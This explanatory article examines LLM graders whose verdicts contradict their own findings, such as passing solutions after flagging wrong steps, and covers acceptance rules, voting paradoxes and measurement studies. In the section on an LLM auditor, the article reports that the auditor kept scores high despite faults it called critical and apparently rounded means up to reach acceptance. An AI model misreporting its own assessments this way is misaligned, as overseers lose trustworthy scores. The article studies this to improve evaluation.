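# Inconsistent verdicts from LLM graders: steps marked wrong, solution passed

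## What does an LLM grader report, and what does an inconsistent verdict look like?

An LLM grader, or LLM judge, is a large language model that assesses work by another model or by a person. Developers use LLM graders to score benchmarks and to supply rewards when training new models, and researchers have begun to test them on real exam scripts. In mathematics and the sciences, the work is usually a solution written as a series of steps that ends in an answer. Many graders comment on each step and then pass or fail the whole solution. A grader sometimes marks several steps wrong but still passes the solution, which makes its report inconsistent.

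### What goes in

A grader always receives the problem and the solution. It may also receive a reference answer (the known correct answer) or a rubric that lists what earns points. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders with and without such material. In their "Blind" setting, the grader sees only the problem and the candidate proof. In the "Full" setting, it also sees a reference solution and a marking scheme. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the marking scheme gives a point for a closed-form expression for each digit of a number. In both settings, the grader has to find the errors and give a grade from 0 to 7.

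Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, worked with rubrics of the kind teachers use. They had 1,752 handwritten copies, already graded by human instructors, from a Belgian mathematics entrance exam for civil engineers. For each question, the model gets an image of the student's work, a list of criteria with points attached, and some instructions. It returns true or false for each criterion, a justification for the examiner, and a paragraph of feedback for the student. Their worked example is a trigonometric equation worth 8 points, where the student's solution omits the negative square root in one case. The model marks the 2-point criterion for that case false and the other four true, and ordinary code adds up the points to give 6 out of 8.

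The model in that system never writes a mark, but many other graders do. A holistic grade is an overall verdict that the grader writes itself, rather than one that code computes from the grader's findings.

Before a grader can judge a solution's steps, someone has to split the solution into them. The easy way is to have the solver number its steps, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) do in *ScalePRM*, a study of how to train step graders. *PRISM* (2026), which uses a step grader to guide a search for better solutions, relies on a small program that uses existing step tags or, if it finds none, cuts at blank lines. In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had another language model split the solutions, and cut by hand wherever that model had altered the solution. Their benchmark has 2,400 solutions with an average of 20.8 steps; the longest has 470.

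How a solution is split into steps affects what the grader reports. Two errors on separate lines count as two wrong steps, but the same two errors on one line count as one. *PRISM* lists poorly split steps among its limitations, because a label carries less information when it covers only part of a thought or several thoughts at once.

### What comes back

Rahman and colleagues trained three kinds of grader that differ only in what they write. An outcome reward model gives a bare Yes or No on the solution. A process reward model judges each step as well, so for a solution of *n* steps its output is

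(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, y)

where each vᵢ is "correct" or "incorrect" and y is Yes or No. The remaining version does the same but writes out a reason before each vᵢ. Each vᵢ is a step label, a step with the label "incorrect" is a flagged step (whether or not the label is right), and y is the overall verdict.

Process reward models are so named because their judgments are commonly used as rewards in training. Earlier ones produced a number for each step. Generative verifiers produce text, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes them as first writing a critique of the step and then using it to score the step.

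In the formula, the verdict y is separate from the step labels. A language model writes its output from left to right, so the labels come before the verdict and can influence it. Rahman and colleagues rely on this influence when they treat the final verdict as an implicit summary of the step labels. But the labels don't determine the verdict, and the format allows a model to write "incorrect" twice and then "Yes".

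Their grading prompt shows what a consistent report looks like. The model must mark every step "correct" or "incorrect", with no partial credit, and then answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" One of the sample reports in the prompt concerns an investment that should grow to $60,000 in five years. The student computes 1.0175 to the power of 20 as about 1.41907, when the true value is about 1.41478. The report flags step 4, which contains this error, step 5, which divides by the wrong number, and step 6, which rounds the result. It describes the rounding itself as fine, and its final verdict is No.

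So a single slip can produce several flags, and the number of flags is a poor measure of how much went wrong. (The sample report also misses something. It explains the bad figure in step 5 only by the slip in step 4, but the division is off too: 60,000 divided by 1.419067 is about 42,281, and the student has 42,354. The label is right and the reason is incomplete.)

Other systems return more or less than this. The graders in Ai and colleagues' benchmark must name one of seven error types for each wrong step and explain the cause. The *PRISM* prompt requires a note of at most twelve words and a score of +1, 0 or −1 for each step, then a separate check of the final answer, then an overall line. Other graders may report only whether the solution contains an error and where the first one is.

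A grader can label a correct step "incorrect", which is a false flag, or label an incorrect step "correct", which is a missed error. Rahman and colleagues wrote a second prompt for a model to criticise a finished grading report. In it, they warn of both mistakes, of right labels with wrong reasons, and of an "inconsistent final verdict", where the step analysis does not match the overall conclusion. This kind of second check, on whether the issues a grader reports exist and justify its score, is called meta-verification.

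### The answer and the argument

A grader can judge whether the final answer is right or whether the reasoning is sound. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often the two judgments differ. They had three frontier models solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and collected 237 numbered solutions with no errors planted in them. For each solution, they recorded whether the final answer was correct and, separately, the first step that made a false claim.

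Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, and 83 had a wrong answer. The other 24, about one in six of the right answers, contained an error in the reasoning. A grader that checks only the final answer will pass all 24. Yeadon and colleagues say this can happen when the model has memorised the item, guesses well, or makes an error whose effect cancels out.

The figure of 24 is less certain than it looks. To establish the true labels, the team compared annotations by physicists with the outcome of a debate between two language models. Among solutions that both had covered, the two sources agreed on whether the answer was right for 95.6%, but on whether the reasoning contained an error for only 79.3%. When both identified a faulty step, it was the same step about half the time. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 cases. Judging an argument is harder than judging an answer,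 for people as well as models, which matters when a grader's step labels conflict with its verdict.

### Twelve pens and eight pens

The problem is to find the total cost of 12 pens at 3 pounds each and 8 pens at 2 pounds each. The table shows a made-up three-step solution and a grader's report on it.

| Step | Solution | True value | Grader's label | Grader's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 3 = 38 | 36 | incorrect | 12 × 3 is 36 |
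| 2 | 8 × 2 = 14 | 16 | incorrect | 8 × 2 is 16 |
| 3 | 38 + 14 = 52 | 52 | correct | the addition is right |
| Overall | 52 pounds | 52 pounds | correct | |

The first product is 2 too high and the second is 2 too low, so the errors cancel and the total is correct. The grader identified both errors and explained them correctly, but then passed the solution.

When a grader marks a step wrong but passes the solution, whether that is a contradiction depends on the acceptance rule, which states when a solution should pass. An inconsistent verdict is a pass that this rule forbids, given the steps the grader itself flagged. The pass is therefore inconsistent if the rule requires every step to be correct, but not if it requires only that the answer match.

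The grader could also have marked step 3 wrong. *PRISM* prompts the model to mark a step wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step. Under that instruction, all three steps would be marked wrong, even though 38 plus 14 is 52, and passing the solution would look even odder.

Someone who knows the acceptance rule can spot an inconsistent verdict without doing any arithmetic, because the report shows both the flagged steps and the pass. But they can't tell from the conflict alone which of the two is wrong. If the solution had correctly written 36 and 16, and the grader had still flagged both lines and passed the total, the report would have the same labels, but the flags would be false and the pass would be deserved.

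A report without a conflict can still be wrong. A grader that labels all three lines of the original solution "correct" and passes it is consistent, but it has missed two errors in basic multiplication.

Inconsistent reports matter more because benchmark scores and training pipelines often keep only the final verdict. In one of the reward schemes that Rahman and colleagues tried, the reward depends only on the final Yes or No, so a Yes on the pens solution, with two steps marked wrong, would get the same reward as a Yes on a flawless solution.

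### Other ways a grader can be inconsistent

Most research on "inconsistent" LLM judges is about inconsistencies that take at least two judgments to show up. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) lists the familiar forms: different verdicts when the same query runs again, a preference for whichever response comes first, and circular preferences. The pens report contradicts itself within a single judgment.

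An LLM grader can reach different verdicts when it repeats the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each on 29 tasks. The flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the majority outcome, averaged 13.6% and reached 56% on one question. Both models are old by now, and Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, so the rate may well be lower on ordinary material.

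Newer models' scores still vary between runs, though mostly by small amounts. Schaus and Ronval found that two runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash over the same exam copies differed by 0.58 points on average on a 40-point scale. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), each grader scored the same final submissions three times. The average difference was 2 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol and for Opus 5.5, and 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash. All three scores matched for 33% of the submissions that Gemini 3.8 Flash graded and for none of those that GPT-6 Luna graded. Gemini's scores tended to match because they were at the maximum.

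Two runs can disagree even when each is coherent. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, passes a submission only if it meets every relevant item of a rubric. If one run finds all the items satisfied and another finds one missing, the first should pass the submission and the second should fail it. Each verdict then follows from that run's findings. Runs can also agree when each is incoherent. A grader that returned the pens report fifty times out of fifty would have a flip rate of zero.

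In a different kind of inconsistency, the scores a judge gives two responses separately conflict with its preference when it compares them side by side. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count a conflict when the response with the higher score fails to win the comparison, or when two responses have equal scores and one of them wins. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this happened in 23.32% of pairs. They attribute much of it to the five-point scale, on which two responses of different quality can both get a 4.

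That forgiving explanation is probably fair for scores and preferences, since a coarse scale loses information and a close pair can go either way. *Pair Difficulty Matters* also argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for ranking. But the explanation doesn't fit the pens report, which involves no second response and no close call. The grader correctly marked two multiplications wrong and then passed the solution.

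## When is it a contradiction to pass a solution with flagged steps?

The pens solution has two wrong products but a correct total, so passing it is proper under an answer-only rule. Passing it is a contradiction under an every-step rule, which fails a solution for a single wrong step. Many real grading rules fall between the two.

### Three rules for one solution

Partial credit with a pass mark is a third kind of rule, and the same solution can pass or fail under it depending on how points are assigned. If each line of the pens solution is worth one point and the pass mark is two, the solution fails because it earns only the point for the addition. If it instead starts with seven points and loses one for each small slip, and the pass mark is five, it passes with exactly five. Someone who knows that a grader gave partial credit, but not how many points each step carried, can't tell whether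 the pass was legitimate.

One formula covers all three rules. Let vᵢ be 1 if the grader labels step i correct and 0 if it labels it incorrect, let wᵢ be the points for that step, and let T be the pass mark. The solution passes when

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ T

This is the every-step rule if T equals the total number of points available, and the answer-only rule if all the points go to a separate check of the final answer. Otherwise, a pass is inconsistent only when the points for the unflagged steps add up to less than T.

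The choice of rule can change a score substantially. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5,000 proofs by language models. Former contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or its national selection rounds marked them correct or incorrect. On problems with a final answer, the team scored models by the answer alone and then by the answer plus a valid proof. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may lose less.

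Some grading prompts don't make clear whether the final verdict covers the whole solution or only the final answer. The closing question in Rahman and colleagues' prompt, read literally, is only about the final answer, so the truthful reply for the pens solution is Yes. Their warning against inconsistent final verdicts suggests that they meant the whole solution. A model could reasonably read the question either way.

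### Good reasons to let a wrong step go

A solution with a wrong step can still be sound if the solver corrects the error later. For example, a student solving √(x + 6) = x squares both sides to get x² − x − 6 = 0, then writes "so x = 3 or x = −2". The value −2 is wrong because √(−2 + 6) is 2, but the solution is sound if the student checks both values in the next line and rejects −2. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, trained a grader to find the first wrong step in a solution. They instruct it in the prompt to count a step as correct if a later correction is accurate, and they use rejecting an extra root as their example.

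The conclusion may also not depend on the wrong step. Suppose the pens solution had the right products and a stray remark that 52 is a prime number. The total would still be correct. Wu and colleagues remove most such steps before grading by having a language model rewrite the solver's long working as a short solution, without the dead ends and abandoned assumptions. But when experts checked 50 solutions that the grader had flagged, they found two that were correct and looked wrong only because a poor summary had left gaps in the argument.

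Under the *OPV* prompt, a solution that tries several approaches passes if its conclusion is right and at least one approach is sound, even if another contains a wrong step. But the grader is supposed to return the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if all steps are correct. To pass a solution with one sound approach and one broken one, the grader has to return −1 even though a step is wrong.

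A slip may also be too small to matter. Wu and colleagues told their human annotators not to count a flawed step as an error if two or three sentences would fix it. The grader's prompt has no such exception and requires every small inference to be checked. A model that follows the prompt exactly may flag an imperfect step that the annotators accepted, which is a false flag by their standard.

### Where the leniency goes

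*OPV* applies most of its leniency when labeling steps. It counts a repaired step as correct, so a step that is still flagged should be a real error. Passing the solution anyway is a contradiction, unless another approach in the solution works.

*The Open Proof Corpus* is lenient in the verdict, counting a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. A proof loses about a point for a small computational mistake that is easy to fix, or for a missed edge case that is easy to settle. A judge can therefore flag two such errors and pass the proof without contradicting itself. The pens solution passed under this scheme, but Dekoninck and colleagues designed it for olympiad proofs, where arithmetic is incidental. Arithmetic is the whole task in the pens problem, so a sensible teacher would take off more.

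Under this rule, the kind of flag matters as well as the number. A proof can pass with two arithmetic slips, but any one of these faults fails it: calling a non-obvious step trivial, leaving out heavy algebra, generalising from a pattern without proving it, or citing a theorem that is hard to find.

The prompt for LLM judges repeats the rule and adds that the judge may leave an error unpenalised, depending on its severity and context. So a judge that flags three small slips and passes the proof may have deducted points for only two. That discretion is probably fair, but it makes the verdict very hard to check, because nobody can show that the pass broke the rule unless the report gives the points lost for each flaw.

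Sometimes a flag doesn't mean a step is wrong. To speed up the human judges, Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini list up to four possible issues in each proof, without giving a verdict. The model had to flag any step the proof called trivial, even if the model also judged it trivial, and include an issue when in doubt. A human judge can therefore pass a proof with four such flags without contradicting them.

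A much stricter rule appears in Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their system has a language model write an olympiad proof, check it and revise it. The checking prompt allows a solution to count as correct "only if every step is rigorously justified", and it sorts problems into two classes:

- A critical error breaks the chain of reasoning. It can be a false calculation such as 2 + 3 = 6 or a logical fallacy. The model must not check later steps that rely on the error, but it must still check any independent parts.
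- A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. The model assumes the conclusion and reads on.

Both products in the pens solution would be critical errors. The model would still check step 2, which doesn't depend on step 1, but it would skip step 3, because the addition relies on both earlier steps.

One sample verdict in the prompt is that the approach "is viable but contains several Justification Gaps". This is not a pass, because the prompt classifies a solution with gaps as incorrect or incomplete. But anyone converting this verdict to a Yes or No could easily read "viable" as Yes, and so introduce a contradiction that wasn't in the grader's output.

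A rule this strict works only if its flags are reliable, because one false flag fails a good solution. Huang and Yang concede that a minor gap "may not even be well defined", since one reader may see a gap where another sees a concise argument. They also report that their checker sometimes flags steps that mathematicians would accept. An optional extra pass reviews each reported issue and deletes the mistaken ones.

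### The every-step rule in numbers

With 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the every-step rule makes the verdict y the product of the step labels:

y = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

A single zero makes the product zero. For the pens solution it is 0 × 0 × 1 = 0, a fail.

In practice, a proof can also fail without containing a wrong step. A proof about all whole numbers that treats only the even ones may be correct in every line and still be incomplete, so a grader can reasonably label every step correct and fail the proof. With any extra requirement of this kind, the inequality y ≤ vᵢ still holds for every step, which means the verdict can't be better than the worst label.

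The same holds when a grader gives probabilities instead of labels. If all the steps are right, then step 3 is right, so the chance that all are right can't exceed the chance that step 3 is:

P(all steps right) ≤ the smallest P(step i right)

Suppose a grader follows the every-step rule and its confidence in four steps is 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95. Its confidence in the whole solution can't exceed 0.30, the lowest of the four. If the steps are independent, it should be their product, about 0.24. If they aren't, it can be lower, but not below 0.10, because the chances of error (0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.05) add up to 0.90 and the chance of at least one error can't exceed that sum. Reporting 0.8 for the whole solution is therefore incoherent, however the steps depend on each other. Reporting 0.8 for the final answer alone would not be.

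The bound works in only one direction, so a grader can be confident in every step and still doubt the solution. If it is 95% sure of each of 20 steps, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is about 0.36. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both steps and solutions, it will approve all 20 steps and fail the solution. It can't coherently flag a step and pass the solution with that shared cut-off, because the solution can't be more likely to be correct than any of its steps. But it can if the cut-offs differ. For example, a grader might flag any step below 0.9 and pass any solution above 0.5. It would then flag a step at 0.8 and pass the solution at 0.7, and those probabilities are coherent. The fault, if there is one, is that the grader labels a step "incorrect" when it only mildly doubts it.

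### What voting can and can't do

Developers often run a grader several times and take a majority vote. With an odd number of judges, either different models or repeated runs of one model, voting can't produce a flagged step and a pass if every judge follows the every-step rule. If a majority flags step 2, every judge in that majority must also reject the solution, so the majority vote rejects it too. If a panel's combined report does flag a step and pass the solution, at least one judge flagged that step and passed the solution.

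Passing a solution with a flagged step is a contradiction only if the same threshold applies to steps and verdicts. When Wu and colleagues screened 674,000 solutions, they ran their grader eight times on each and marked a solution as faulty only if at least six runs reported an error. They took no separate vote on steps. If they had flagged steps by simple majority, five runs would have been enough to flag a step but not to fail the solution.

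Voting can create the opposite conflict, in which every step passes but the solution fails. This can happen when each judge finds one error and no two judges flag the same step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | incorrect | correct | correct | fail |
| Judge B | correct | incorrect | correct | fail |
| Judge C | correct | correct | incorrect | fail |
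| Majority | correct | correct | correct | fail |

All three judges follow the rule. Each step passes by two votes to one, and the solution fails unanimously.

The puzzle comes from legal theory. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, imagined a criminal appeal before three judges. The defendant argues that the confession was coerced and that the jury was improperly selected. One judge accepts the complaint about the confession, another accepts the complaint about the jury, and the third accepts neither. Each complaint loses two to one, yet two of the three judges think the trial was defective. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox and stress that the choice of voting procedure decides the outcome. In the table, likewise, a vote on the steps followed by the every-step rule passes the solution, while a vote on the verdicts fails it.

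*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives a general condition that explains why a majority vote among consistent judges can fail a solution whose steps are all marked right, but can't pass one with a step marked wrong. Under the every-step rule, "step 2 is wrong" conflicts with "the solution passes". Any two majorities share at least one judge, and a consistent judge won't accept both statements, so they can't both win a majority. The paradox needs at least three statements that conflict only when taken together, such as "step 1 is right", "step 2 is right" and "the solution fails". All three can win majorities because three majorities need not have any judge in common.

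That condition causes a problem for the rule that one sound approach is enough. Suppose judge A accepts only the first approach, judge B accepts only the second, and judge C accepts neither. The panel rejects each approach two to one, but it passes the solution two to one because A and B each accept one approach. All three judges followed the rule, so voting alone produces the inconsistent verdict. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, describes this version for courts.

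List also calculated how often the paradox should occur. If there are two steps and three judges, and every pattern of labels is equally likely, the chance is about 9%, and it approaches 25% as the panel grows. In a more realistic case, the two-step solution is flawless and each judge is right about each step with probability p, somewhat better than chance. If their errors are independent, each judge passes the whole solution with probability p². When p is below about 0.71, p² is below one half, so a large panel will almost certainly approve both steps but fail the solution. With 20 steps, judges would need an accuracy of about 96.6% on each step to avoid this. Repeated runs of one model probably share many of their mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide to LLM panels.

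Neither procedure is always better. In the two-step case, List shows that voting on the steps is at least as likely as voting on the overall verdict to give the right answer when both steps are right, and that the reverse holds when at least one step is wrong. This gives graders a reason to vote on steps if they mainly want to avoid rejecting good solutions, and on verdicts if they are more worried about passing bad ones.

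The guarantee against a flagged step and a pass also no longer holds when the two votes come from separate samples. Suppose five runs label the steps and another five give only a verdict. Step 2 is the only doubtful step, and each run has an even chance of judging it wrong. By majority vote, the first five runs flag the step half the time and the other five pass the solution half the time, so a quarter of the combined reports show both a flagged step and a pass. No run has contradicted itself, because none gave both a label and a verdict.

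## How often do graders overrule their own findings?

Counting how often graders overrule themselves requires a grader's findings, its verdict on the same work, and a rule that connects the two. Few published studies have all three. The most direct count comes from fact-checking. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had language models list the evidence for and against a claim and then judge it.

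### Evidence on both sides

The claims come from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset that allows four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. Xu used 285 of its claims, 150 of them labeled "conflicting". One claim with that label is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but indicates a possible risk for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The judges received evidence collected by the dataset's annotators, so no judge could miss one side because of a poor search.

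Xu's prompt supplies the rule. A judge should answer "conflicting" if the evidence both supports and refutes the same part of a claim, or supports one part and refutes another. "Supports" is only for evidence that "consistently supports the claim". So a judge that lists items on both sides and then picks a side breaks the rule, much as a grader does when it flags a step and passes the solution under an every-step rule. (The parallel isn't perfect, since a one-sided verdict can be a rejection as well as an approval.)

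The judge worked in two stages. It first received the claim and the evidence and wrote its two lists, with no mention of verdicts. Then, in a new conversation, it received the claim, the evidence and its lists, and gave a verdict. Xu took the "conflicting" claims that a judge had still marked "supports" or "refutes" and checked whether the judge's lists contained items favoring the opposite verdict.

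| Judge | One-sided verdicts on "conflicting" claims | Verdicts against items the judge had listed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 | 47% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 | 35% |

The median number of opposing items was two for every judge, so most of these cases had more than one. The counts are small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Terra runs from about 48% to 81%.

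In the remaining cases, the judge listed no findings against its verdict. The verdict followed from the findings, so if the dataset's label is right, the list of findings was wrong or incomplete. This was the more common failure for Mistral Small 4, occurring in 24 of 37 verdicts.

The labels are uncertain. Xu planned an independent human check but didn't complete it. In a trial round, two reviewers judged the same 20 claims using the same written instructions. One marked three claims as conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common.

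That affects the count less than it might seem to, because the label only determines which verdicts Xu looked at. The judge's list conflicts with its verdict whether or not the label is right. But it does leave open whether the list or the verdict is wrong. If a claim labeled "conflicting" is actually false, then "refutes" was the right verdict and the supporting items on the judge's list were weak evidence. This would be the fact-checking equivalent of a grader marking a correct step wrong and then rightly passing the solution.

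### Did the judges notice the conflict without being asked to list it?

Xu also ran the judges in the ordinary way, without lists, and they gave one-sided verdicts on 21.3% (Mistral Small 4) to 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b) of the 150 "conflicting" claims. These percentages measure errors against the dataset's label rather than self-contradiction, since in some cases the judge may never have identified the second side.

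These rates are probably low for errors of this kind, because the prompt strongly favours "conflicting". It lists four situations that call for that verdict, forbids the judge to change such a case to "refutes", and gives three worked examples that all end in "conflicting". When Xu replaced this with a bare description of the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%. The judges also ruled for or against some claims labelled "not enough evidence", so the problem may be a general tendency to rule one way or the other.

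To find out whether the judges had detected the conflicts, Xu asked each one again, in a fresh conversation with only the claim and the evidence, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 "conflicting" claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. These answers don't just reflect a tendency to say yes, because on claims where the judges had correctly given a one-sided verdict, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time.

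Xu discarded the results for the other two judges. Before running this probe, Xu had decided to keep a judge's results only if it answered yes on at least 70% of the claims it had ruled "conflicting". gpt-oss-120b answered yes on 56% and Mistral Small 4 on 54%.

The probe is weaker evidence than the lists because it compares answers from two separate conversations, and neither answer contradicts itself. Xu similarly says the probe shows that a model can recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it had recognised it when it ruled. Some of the mismatch is also ordinary variation. Even GPT-5.6 Terra said yes to only 79% of the claims it had ruled "conflicting".

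Writing the lists first reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's one-sided verdicts on "conflicting" claims from 44 to 27, and two of the other three judges also improved. But it also raised Terra's wrong "conflicting" verdicts from 9 to 20 on the 100 claims whose evidence points one way. Much of Terra's improvement therefore came from calling claims "conflicting" more often, whatever the evidence.

Xu checked the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b assigned to its possible next words for signs of uncertainty, and found them no help. In 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict word never fell below 0.99998. In the 57 responses that wrongly took a side, "conflicting" wasn't among the twenty most likely options. The output format puts a short explanation before the verdict, and the side is already fixed by the end of that explanation.

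This run used a different hosting service from the main experiment. With the same model and prompt, the two runs gave the same verdict on only 217 of 279 claims, so the figures for gpt-oss-120b are less reliable than their decimal places imply.

### Critical faults and unchanged scores

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers publish structured packages of claims, code, evidence and failed attempts instead of ordinary papers. They also built an LLM auditor for these packages. It lists the faults it finds, rates the severity of each, and scores six aspects of the package from 1 to 5. The overall grade depends on the mean of the six scores and on whether each one meets a minimum.

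The auditor was tested on packages made from 23 machine-learning papers, each with five planted faults. One of the five was a claim recommending an approach that the package's own records mark as a dead end. The auditor found this fault in all 23 packages and called it critical in 22. For the relevant score, the rubric prescribes a 1 when the records contradict the claims and a 2 when the records are only boilerplate. The auditor gave a 3 or a 4 to all 22 packages where it had called the fault critical.

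Liu and colleagues planted the fault, so the grader was right to flag it and should have given a lower score. The rule is also explicit. This is a clear case of a grader overruling its own finding, though it concerns one of six scores and not the final pass or fail.

The 22 cases also involve only one auditor and one type of fault. The auditor caught every fabricated claim too, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether it lowered the score for those.

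The auditor also rounded up the overall mean in 17 of the 23 packages, just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. In a made-up example, scores of 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 have a mean of 3.67. If the threshold were 3.7, rounding the mean to 3.7 would turn a rejection into an acceptance. The auditor would be misreporting the average of its own scores rather than ignoring a fault.

This figure is less well supported than the 22 cases. The appendix confirms those cases and gives the scores, but it lacks the rounding breakdown promised in the main text. Readers therefore can't tell how large the adjustments were, or whether some were ordinary rounding to one decimal place.

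If both counts are right, at least 16 of the 23 packages had both problems (22 + 17 − 23 = 16). The true mean in those packages was already below the threshold, and scoring the dead-end fault as the rubric prescribes would have lowered it by a further 0.17 to 0.5 points.

### A share of what?

The percentages in these studies are shares of different things, so none of the studies shows that graders overrule themselves about 70% of the time.

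Suppose a grader marks 1,000 solutions under the every-step rule and flags at least one step in every solution it fails.

| Grader's report | Sound solutions | Solutions with a wrong step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, no flagged step | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| Pass, with a flagged step | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Fail | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The grader gave 40 inconsistent verdicts, which can be reported in at least three ways:

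- 4% of all gradings (40 of 1,000)
- 10% of passes (40 of 400)
- 60% of wrong passes (30 of 50)

The last figure also has a different numerator, because it leaves out 10 of the 40 inconsistent passes. In those 10, the grader wrongly flagged a step in a sound solution, so the pass was correct.

People who rely on a benchmark score mostly care about the share of passes, because only passes add to the score. The share of errors is useful for diagnosis. In this example, a check for flagged steps would catch 60% of the wrong passes. But the share of errors doesn't show how common the problem is, because even when a grader makes very few errors, a high share of them can be of this kind.

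Xu's 67% for GPT-5.6 Terra is a share of its errors. The same 18 verdicts are only about 12% of the 150 "conflicting" claims. The choice of denominator also changes the ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra overruled its own list more often than gpt-oss-120b as a share of errors (67% against 47%), but less often as a share of all "conflicting" claims (12% against 18%), because gpt-oss-120b gave more than twice as many one-sided verdicts.

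Liu and colleagues' figure of 22 out of 22 is a share of critical findings of one type. Their figure of 17 out of 23 is a share of all gradings, but every package in the set contained planted faults.

*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of AI agents that make slide decks for banks, compares an Opus model's verdict on a deck with the total score from the same judgment. A cut-off at 70 points reproduces 86% of the 153 verdicts and misclassifies about 21. The scores of the two groups overlap between 56 and 79, so some decks got the better verdict with a lower score than decks that got the worse one. But the cut-off was chosen to fit these data. Unless the judge was told to apply it, the 14% of verdicts that don't match show how loosely the score and the verdict are related, not that the judge contradicted itself.

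Averaging 67%, 74% and 14% would mix different kinds of share, so the result would not describe any grader. Converting one kind into another requires the full table of counts, which these studies don't provide.

### Step-by-step mathematics

We found no direct measurement of how often graders overrule their own findings in the case that matters most here, where a mathematics grader labels each step and then passes or fails the solution. One may exist, but the usual tests don't produce it. On ProcessBench, the benchmark Rahman and colleagues used, a grader has to identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. It doesn't have to give a separate verdict, so a contradictory one doesn't affect the result. Rahman and colleagues' graders write both step labels and a verdict, but the main results don't count contradictions between them.

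Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, come closest to answering this question. They had three small open models grade solutions to linear equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. For each solution, the model had to report whether the final answer was right, whether the whole solution was valid, and which step, if any, was the first wrong one. Some solutions were fully correct, some had an error that made the answer wrong, and some had a wrong step but a correct answer. Each kind had a standard version and a version with unusual but valid extra steps, such as doubling both sides.

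An inconsistent pass is a report in which the grader calls the whole solution valid but also identifies a wrong step. Mazdarani and Toxtli give the accuracy of each answer separately, so we can set limits on the rate of inconsistent passes but can't calculate it exactly.

Among solutions with a wrong step and a correct answer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrongly marked 1.7% as valid in the standard form and 28% in the form with detours. Inconsistent passes can't be more common than wrong passes, so their rate in the form with detours is between 0 and 28%. The true rate could well be near zero, because a model that marks a flawed solution as valid may also mark no step as wrong, which is mistaken but consistent.

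One result in their tables does seem possible only if some verdicts contradicted the grader's own findings. They trained a version of Qwen3-14B on written explanations, ran it seven times per solution, and combined the reports by majority vote on each answer. On standard-form solutions with a wrong step and a correct final answer, the combined report identified exactly the right step in 27% of cases but called the solution invalid in only 13%. So in at least 14% of cases, it correctly located the error but didn't reject the solution.

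Voting among consistent runs can't produce this combination, so some individual runs must have contradicted themselves, unless malformed outputs account for the gap. I wouldn't put much weight on the combination, though, because it may be an error. No other entry in the tables shows the same pattern, and 27.17% of 360 solutions isn't a whole number.

The opposite conflict, a rejection without a wrong step, is far more common in the voted results. On fully correct solutions with detours, a majority vote over seven runs of gpt-oss-20b without extra training found no wrong step in 96% of solutions, but called only 19% valid. At least 77% of the combined reports therefore found no wrong step but still did not call the solution valid. In single runs of the same model, the two figures were almost equal, at 24.7% and 24.4%. The likely cause is the voting paradox, in which most runs reject a solution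 but blame different steps, so no single step gets a majority.

These are small models and simple equations, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model grades an olympiad proof. But Mazdarani and Toxtli could easily obtain the missing rate, since they already have both answers for every solution. They would only need to count how often "valid" appears next to a numbered wrong step. For graders that write their findings as prose, a second model could compare each explanation with its verdict, as in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026).

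## Does a correct final answer make graders excuse bad steps?

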